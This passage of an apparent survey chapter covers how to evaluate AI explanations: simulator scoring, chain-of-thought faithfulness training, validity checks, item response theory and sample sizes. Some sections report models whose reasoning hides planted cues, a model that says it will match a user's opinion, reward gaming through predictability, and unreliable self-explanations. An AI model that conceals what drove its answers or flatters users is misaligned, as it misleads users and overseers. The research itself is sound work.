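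### Training a model to be predictable

Simulators answer quickly enough for developers to use their scores in training, which would hardly be possible with people. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this for the reasoning that many language models write before they answer. People often read this "chain of thought" to find out why a model gave its answer, but it may leave out what actually influenced the model. Their main method works as follows:

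1. The researchers add a cue to a question with two possible answers, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
2. The model writes its reasoning and answers. It also answers the question without the cue.
3. A simulator reads the question with the cue, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts the model's answer without the cue. It also makes this prediction without seeing the reasoning.
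4. If the reasoning leads to a wrong prediction, a copy of the model rewrites it, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Training makes reasoning that led to correct predictions more likely and reasoning that led to wrong ones less likely. Cases where the reasoning made the difference between a right and a wrong prediction get extra weight.

The model may still follow the professor. The reward is for reasoning that reveals whether it did.

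This worked well for gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model from OpenAI. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator recognized only 12 percent of the cases in which the cue changed the answer before training. After training, it recognized 87 percent, with false alarms in less than 3 percent of the other cases. Across four datasets, the geometric mean of the success rates on the two kinds of case rose by 31 to 48 points. The model also learned to disclose the influence of cues it had not been trained on.

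The gains were much smaller, about two points, when a language model wrote varied follow-up questions instead. On two of the four datasets, even this gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from better reasoning, since the simulator improved without reading the reasoning. Rewarding predictability carries this risk in general. If developers trained the example network to be predictable, it could succeed by calling every review positive, which people could predict without an explanation. Hase and Potts could detect the problem only because they also had the simulator predict without the reasoning.

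The effects of training were also fairly specific. With another model, training raised the combined measure from 34 to 72 percent for cues that favored an answer, but only from 53 to 57 percent for cues that argued against one. Training on cues did not carry over to the varied follow-up questions, nor did training on those questions carry over to cues. When the researchers put the cue in the follow-up question instead of the original one, the model had to guess which influence to discuss. The model's reasoning may therefore still omit some influences after training.

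Language models made all the scored predictions, so the study does not show how much the new reasoning would help people. It probably would help in some cases. In one example, a user asks whether eating her husband's donut was wrong and adds that she thinks it wasn't. The trained model reasons that eating it was wrong, then writes that it will adjust its response to match her view. A person who read this could easily predict how the model would answer if she hadn't given her opinion.

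### Explanations that help weak simulators and mislead strong ones

Hase and Potts knew what might have influenced the model because they had planted the cues. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied unexpected behavior that arose without planted cues, mostly in replies to real users' prompts. For instance, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When an investigating agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only one of 30 replies contained the mistake. The agent concluded that the original names had caused it.

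The researchers trained two language models to explain their own behavior. The models learned by imitating the agent's reports, not from simulators' scores. Five simulators of different ability then predicted whether particular edits to a prompt would change a model's behavior, both from the conversation alone and with the model's explanation added.

Before training, the models' explanations did not help any of the simulators. After training, they helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to confident, specific claims in the explanations about what would change the behavior, many of which were wrong.

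The same explanations can improve one simulator's predictions and worsen another's. Suppose the explanations point to the right prediction 65 percent of the time, and every simulator follows them. A simulator that scores 55 percent on its own gains 10 points, and one that scores 80 percent loses 15. Testing only the weaker simulator would make the explanations look useful, even though a person who could judge the conversation well would do better without them.

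A separate test with planted cues shows that the trained explanations could be unreliable. Users described a personal conflict and gave their opinion about who was at fault. When the smaller trained model, Qwen3-8B, was asked to explain its verdict, its explanations mentioned the user's opinion in 84 percent of the cases where that opinion had changed the verdict and in 82 percent of the cases where it had made no difference.

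Given these results, tool builders can easily game the score by reporting scores from only a weak simulator. Developers who train explanations against a single simulator could get a similarly misleading result unintentionally. They should at least test the explanations on simulators not used in training, including stronger ones.

### Information about the task instead of the model

An explanation can also improve predictions by helping the simulator with the task. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had three language models answer questions about short passages. A simulator, GPT-5-mini, then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how much different explanations of the original answer raised the share of exactly right predictions:

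| Explanation | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence that most influenced the answer | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential evidence, rewritten by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word or short phrase | −1.1 to 0.6 |

A second simulator, DeepSeek-R1, also benefited most from the reasoning written before the answer. To find out what the reasoning contributed, Hong and Roth gave the simulator one model's reasoning and had it predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning raised the simulator's accuracy by 24.0 points when it predicted Llama's answers and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models' answers. About three quarters of the gain therefore seems to come from information not specific to Llama.

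In one case, the simulator first predicted that the model would give a founding date for the "Office of Eastern Medicine". The model's reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and after receiving this reasoning, the simulator correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. A more careful reader could have noticed this fact in the passage without the model's help, so people who had already read the passage carefully might gain much less from the reasoning.

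Hong and Roth also tested a simulated reader that was a small model trained on the explanations, rather than shown one with each question. Scores from the two methods agreed well for reasoning written before the answer, but poorly for influential words and sentences. An explanation that helps a simulator with the question it accompanies may therefore not teach a learner much about the model. Hong and Roth call it an open question how closely simulators' scores match the way people process explanations.

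### Telling the failures apart

A simulator's score can mislead in different ways, and each needs its own check:

| Failure | What it would look like for the example network | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator ignores the explanation | It reads that "Tuesday" forces a positive output, but still predicts "negative" for a complaint about a Tuesday dinner | Replace the explanation with a false one and see whether the predictions change |
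| The explanation leaks the answer | It reveals that Class 1 means positive | Compare it with an explanation that contains only this information |
| The explanation suits one simulator but not people | It contains a phrase that happens to make that simulator predict "positive" | Test other simulators, then people |

A simulator that ignores an explanation lowers the measured benefit, while leakage raises it, so the two effects can partly cancel out. A small benefit also doesn't prove that the simulator ignored the explanation. Karvonen and colleagues gave language-model predictors three tools, including sparse autoencoders, that read a model's activations. None of the tools improved the predictions overall, but their output changed the predictors' answers, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

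The tools often revealed both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but rarely showed that the first caused the second. One tool describes activations in words, and its descriptions included the causal link for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behavior. In this case, the explanation seems to have lacked the information that the predictor needed.

A simulator can also react to an explanation without using its content. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used language models in place of non-expert readers to judge forecasts of a household's electricity use. Written explanations did not make the judgments more accurate in any of five tasks, but they raised the models' stated confidence. A control with placebo text showed that the presence of text, not its content, caused the rise in confidence. In one task, the models estimated how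 large a forecast's error would be. They were right 41.7 percent of the time with the data alone and 39.2 percent with an explanation added, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These results resemble the false confidence that explanations can give people. But a language model's confidence rating may not have the same causes as a person's, so the experiment cannot show that people would react to the placebo the same way.

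### Screening explanations before testing people

The strongest argument for simulators is that they can narrow down what researchers test on people. Suppose researchers have 100 versions of an explanation tool, ten of which would help people. If eight of these ten and 18 of the other 90 pass a test with simulators, the researchers have to test only 26 versions on people. Eight of the 26 are useful, or 31 percent, compared with 10 percent of the original 100. But the researchers miss the other two useful versions.

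If simulators approved only three of the ten useful versions, the screening would save slightly more work but discard most of the useful versions. This could easily happen on a familiar task, where simulators do well without an explanation and so gain little from one. Screening is safer on tasks that simulators cannot solve on their own.

To tell which of these situations applies, researchers need to give people and simulators the same test items, explanations and instructions. Both groups should take the test with and without explanations, since similar accuracy with an explanation means little if their accuracy without one differs. Researchers should compare the groups on many explanations, including deliberately bad ones, and check whether they make mistakes on the same items. They should also measure how well two groups of people agree with each other, because a simulator is unlikely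 to match people more closely than that.

In existing comparisons, language models resembled people on some tasks but not others. In Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out test, Claude's scores ranked the features in much the same order as people's scores did. According to Lukassen and colleagues, a 2024 study by Bona and colleagues found that language models reached the same conclusions as people about broad qualities of explanations, but were weaker at checking numbers. In Hong and Roth's earlier experiment, explanations seemed to help language models much more than people, although the scoring rules differed.

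Researchers also have to test some of the explanations that simulators rejected with people, or they can't find out how many useful ones the screening missed. A random sample of the rejected explanations would be enough to estimate that number. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel did something similar with their picture-matching program when they tested new participants on both the components it rated easiest and those it rated hardest. A new simulator would need a new comparison, since one of the four in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* did worse with most of the explanations that helped the others.

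## Combining several measures in one study

Simulators and people may give different results, and so may any two measures of understanding. If an explanation helps people on one test but not on another, one of the tests may be faulty, or the two may require different abilities.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues found a disagreement of this kind in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020). Heatmaps helped their participants learn some of the features an image network was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images. The prediction test may have been too hard. Or both results may be right, because a person can know that a network responds to stripes without knowing how much stripes matter compared with everything else in the picture. Researchers need more than two measures to find out which of these explanations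 is correct.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing, and discriminant validity if it does not agree much with measures of something else. Suppose 200 people take three tests on the example network and a test of mental arithmetic that has nothing to do with networks. These correlations are invented:

| | Edit test | Ablation test | Mental arithmetic |
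|---|---|---|---|
| Output test | .62 | .20 | .15 |
| Edit test | | .25 | .10 |
| Ablation test | | | .55 |

Scores on the output and edit tests correlate fairly well with each other and hardly at all with arithmetic scores. Scores on the ablation test correlate more with arithmetic scores than with either of the other two tests, so people who calculate quickly probably do better on it.

If the ablation test's correlation with arithmetic were only .10, it might measure a separate ability, such as knowing the network's structure. But a test on which everybody guesses would also correlate with nothing. Experimenters can check for this by giving people a second set of ablation items and seeing whether the two sets agree. This correlation is the test's reliability, and it limits how well the test can agree with any other:

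highest expected correlation = √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If the output test has a reliability of .8 and the edit test .7, the highest correlation to expect between them is √.56, or about .75. A correlation of .62 is therefore closer to full agreement than it looks.

These correlations compare people, but a tool builder usually wants to compare explanations. Suppose everybody scores ten points higher with explanation A than with explanation B on the output test, but ten points lower on the ablation test. The correlations among people who saw the same explanation would not change, even though A would be better on one test and B on the other.

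### Predicting an AI and deciding with its help

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared forward simulation with the task it often stands in for, in which people make their own decisions with an AI's help. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients, and was right about 75 percent of the time. The explanation was either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognized.

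In one experiment, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted the AI's decision. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendations with explanations. Everyone who saw explanations saw both kinds.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's decision** | | |
| Accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
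| Participants who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| **Making their own decision** | | |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Participants who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

The prediction test did not indicate that people would accept fewer of the AI's errors when they saw similar meals. Preferences reversed between the experiments, and the people making decisions preferred the explanation that led them to accept more errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They suggest that a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, while people making their own decisions can ignore it.

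The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the evidence on preferences. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the explanations in either experiment. The prediction test was also flawed and may have missed a difference. Participants knew the fat content, so they could have scored about 75 percent by assuming that the AI was always right, but they averaged only 64 percent. The decision task also depends on knowing which foods are fatty, so it is not a purer measure of understanding.

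In a third study, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar meals, as most people in the prediction experiment had. The group was very small, but Buçinca and colleagues suspect that thinking aloud made participants pay more attention to the explanations. If so, adding one measure to a study can change the results of another.

### Three ways of ranking heatmaps

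Another experiment compared ratings, task performance and computed scores for three kinds of heatmap. Grad-CAM colors broad areas of a photograph, LIME marks separate sections, and Guided Backpropagation mostly traces edges. Each of 168 graduates in information technology saw one kind. For each of 12 classes of image, such as a breed of dog, they looked at three photographs with heatmaps and estimated how often the network recognized that class correctly. They also predicted which of six images it would classify correctly.

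| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in estimating the network's accuracy | 18 points | 20 points | 21 points |
| Images marked wrongly | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Computed scores on which it was best, out of seven | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The ratings of the three methods did not differ significantly, so they gave no basis for choosing one. People estimated the network's accuracy best with Grad-CAM, but Guided Backpropagation had the best computed scores. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of heatmap studies, also warns against inferring usefulness from ratings.

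The differences in task performance were small, and the way the heatmaps were displayed may have caused them. The photograph was clearly visible behind the Grad-CAM heatmaps, faint behind the LIME heatmaps, and absent behind the third type. The experiment also had no group without heatmaps, so it cannot show that any of the three types helped.

### Several tests for the same people

In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave 42 people three tests on a model that predicts a city's bicycle rentals. The model adds up separate effects, such as those of temperature and time of day, and is not a neural network. Participants saw a curve for each effect. The researchers had trained the model on too little data, so it made systematic errors, such as predicting more rentals in strong wind.

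After practicing on 16 cases, participants predicted rentals themselves. Their average error was 99 bicycles, compared with 121 for the model. They could have made smaller errors than the model by using common sense, without understanding how it worked, so the researchers also asked eight questions about how the model behaves and eight about where it goes wrong. Participants answered about 48 percent of the first set correctly, where guessing would give 20, and about 33 percent of the second, where guessing would give 17. They therefore achieved 35 percent of the possible improvement over guessing on the first set and 20 percent on the second. People may know what a model does without recognizing where it is wrong, but the questions about errors may have been harder.

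Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, analyzed the answers of 107 people who learned how a random forest predicts income. One group chose questions in a chat window, and the other read the same kinds of explanation in a report. The chat group did better at predicting the model's outputs in the final test. But the groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought they understood the model, or in how accurately they predicted its outputs while still learning. An experimenter who had used only one of those last two measures would probably have concluded that the chat made no difference.

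Mindlin and colleagues also tested people before showing them any explanations. In the report group, scores on this first test correlated with final scores at .43. The final test therefore seems to have partly measured what people already believed about income, which is a problem of discriminant validity.

Interviews by Rawshan and colleagues suggest why two tests of the same explanation can disagree. Participants who had seen a model's weights could often predict its output from memory by estimating whether the weighted sum was positive. They found it much harder to work backwards to a change in the input that would alter the output. One participant did this by division while the weights were on the screen, but gave up on exact calculation once the weights were gone. Participants with a decision tree could often find such a change by moving the measurement at the top of the tree across its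 threshold, without following the branches below.

*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) combines factual questions, prediction questions and explanations that people give in their own words. It warns that multiple-choice questions can overstate understanding, because people may recognize an answer they could not have produced.

### A combined study of the example network

None of these studies tested what people know about a network's internal structure. The example network can show how a study might do this. Participants work with several copies of the network, each with its own trigger word in place of "Tuesday". Every copy has two units, A and B, that respond to its trigger word. A coin toss decides what B does:

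- In a backup copy, A and B each add enough to the score to force a positive verdict.
- In a dummy copy, only A does. B responds to the word, but no later part of the network uses it.

Like the earlier networks with one and with fifty trigger units, the two kinds of copy give the same verdict on every possible review. One group of participants sees only reviews and verdicts. The other also sees the units' activations and a diagram of the connections. The study has four parts:

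1. *Free search.* Participants look for a fault in a few copies and describe it in their own words. The group with access to internals can also switch units off, one at a time. This part comes first because the later questions would give away the kind of fault.
2. *Output test.* Participants study ten new copies, without switches. The experimenters then remove the displays and ask for the verdicts on new complaints. Half contain the trigger word and half contain a similar word.
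3. *Edit test.* The experimenters add either the trigger word or a similar word to complaints that a copy labeled negative. Participants predict the new verdicts.
4. *Ablation test.* The experimenters say that A responds to the trigger word and makes the output more positive. For each of the ten copies, participants predict the verdict on a complaint containing the word if A is off. It is positive for a backup copy and negative for a dummy copy.

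The table shows the results that the memorizer, the tool operator and the expert without time for arithmetic, all introduced earlier, would get on average. It also includes a person who knows the trigger words but not the structure.

| Person | Free search | Output | Edit | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizer | Finds no fault | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Tool operator | Finds unit A in about half the copies, but not the word | 50% | 50% | 50% |
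| Person who knows only the trigger words | Names the word, but not the units | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Expert without time for arithmetic | Names the word and the units | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The memorizer reads each complaint and expects a negative verdict, which is right for half the items. The operator's method fails on backup copies, where switching off a single unit never corrects the verdict. The expert needs no arithmetic because the trigger outweighs any sentiment score. If half the output items were mixed reviews with sentiment scores close to zero, she would have to guess on those and would score about 75 percent. One of Rawshan and colleagues' participants had the same difficulty when a sum was close to zero.

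The best evidence of structural understanding would be an ablation score well above 50 percent in the group with access to internals and close to 50 percent in the group without it. The coin toss ensures that people who know only the outputs average 50 percent, whatever they answer. If the group without access scored much higher than that, the questions would probably be leaking the answers. If access improved only the free search, the study would show that the tool helps people find faults, but not that they understood the structure.

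The test also works for individuals, since someone who guesses has only about a 1 percent chance of getting at least nine of ten ablation items right. But it covers a small part of the structure. A participant could learn to check whether B connects to the score without understanding how the network computes sentiment. People who answer correctly also cannot always state the rule, as Baer and colleagues' participants showed, so the experimenters should ask participants to state it as well.

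### Participants, training and the control group

Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule implies that researchers should test a tool for engineers on engineers. But engineers may fail for reasons unrelated to the tool, such as misunderstanding the word "ablate". Experimenters can train participants on a separate network and let each one start the study only after passing a short quiz about the terms and the display. The heatmap experiment excluded people who failed such a quiz twice.

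A trial run can reveal other obstacles. Mindlin and colleagues first tried their study on 80 computer science students, using medical data. The students struggled with the names of the measurements and could not remember numerical thresholds, so the researchers switched to income data with mostly verbal categories.

The control group needs as much time as the other group and an equally useful task. If one group studies reviews and diagrams for an hour while the other studies reviews for half an hour, the extra time may explain the result. In the combined study, the control group could spend the remaining time on more reviews and verdicts. In Kruschel and colleagues' study, both groups saw the curves, and the only difference was whether they got help from a chatbot or from written answers, so the study fairly tests the effect of the chatbot but not that of the curves.

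### Item difficulty

Two tests can appear to disagree because one is much harder. If everyone gets every output item right, the scores do not vary and cannot correlate with anything. Mindlin and colleagues adjusted for difficulty with item response theory, which estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of the items together. In the version they used, the probability of a correct answer is

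P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A person with an ability of 1 has a 73 percent chance of getting an item of difficulty 0 right and a 27 percent chance on an item of difficulty 2. So if two people each get ten items right, the one who had harder items scores higher. But when everyone answers the same items, this version ranks people in the same order as counting their correct answers.

The formula also assumes that somebody with very low ability is almost always wrong. On a question with two options, that person is right half the time. A version that allows for guessing is

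P = ½ + ½ × 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

which raises the two probabilities to 87 and 63 percent. Neither version shows why an item is hard. An ablation item that requires long arithmetic and one that requires knowledge of a backup unit may have the same difficulty, so experimenters still have to read the items.

### Deciding in advance what counts

The more measures a study has, the more likely it is that at least one will show a significant difference by chance. The combined study has at least five scores, if naming the word and finding the units count separately. If access to internals had no effect and the scores were independent, the chance that at least one of five would differ significantly at the 5 percent level would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent.

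Researchers can guard against this by preregistering the study, which means publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Here they would name the ablation score as the main result and state which participants they would exclude. Barez and colleagues similarly advise researchers evaluating interpretability methods to define success at the start and to report every dimension of the evaluation, not only the favorable ones.

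The researchers behind the heatmap experiment preregistered a prediction that Guided Backpropagation would do best in both ratings and task performance. In the paper, they replaced this prediction with open questions, explaining that the earlier research was less clear than they had thought. Because the preregistration is public, readers can see that the results contradicted the original prediction.

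### How many participants

Suppose one in five people with access to internals learns to read the diagram and gets all ten ablation items right, while the others guess. Their group then averages 60 percent, ten points more than the control group. Chance alone gives the control group's scores a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of 15.8 points. In the group with access it is 24.5 points, because a few people score 100. The number of people needed in each group is about

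(1.96 + 0.84)² × (24.5² + 15.8²) / 10² ≈ 67

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

With five experts in each group, the difference between the averages has a standard error of √((24.5² + 15.8²) / 5), or 13 points. The observed difference would have to be about 30 points to be significant, so the study would detect the real ten-point difference only about one time in ten. There is also a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) that none of the five people with access learns to read the diagram. The auditing game has the same weakness because it had only four teams.

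Longer tests reduce the effect of lucky guesses but not the real differences between people, so with 40 copies instead of ten, each group would still need about 41 people. Researchers also have to recruit extra people to allow for exclusions. Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people and kept 107. At that rate, a study that needs 134 people would have to recruit about 250.

A handful of experts can be enough if the effect is very large. If four in five experts learned to read the diagram, the group with access would average 90 percent, 40 points above the group without it, and five people per group would probably be enough to detect the difference. But researchers who choose a small group for this reason should say beforehand that they expect an effect this large, and should not treat a nonsignificant result as evidence that the tool does not help.
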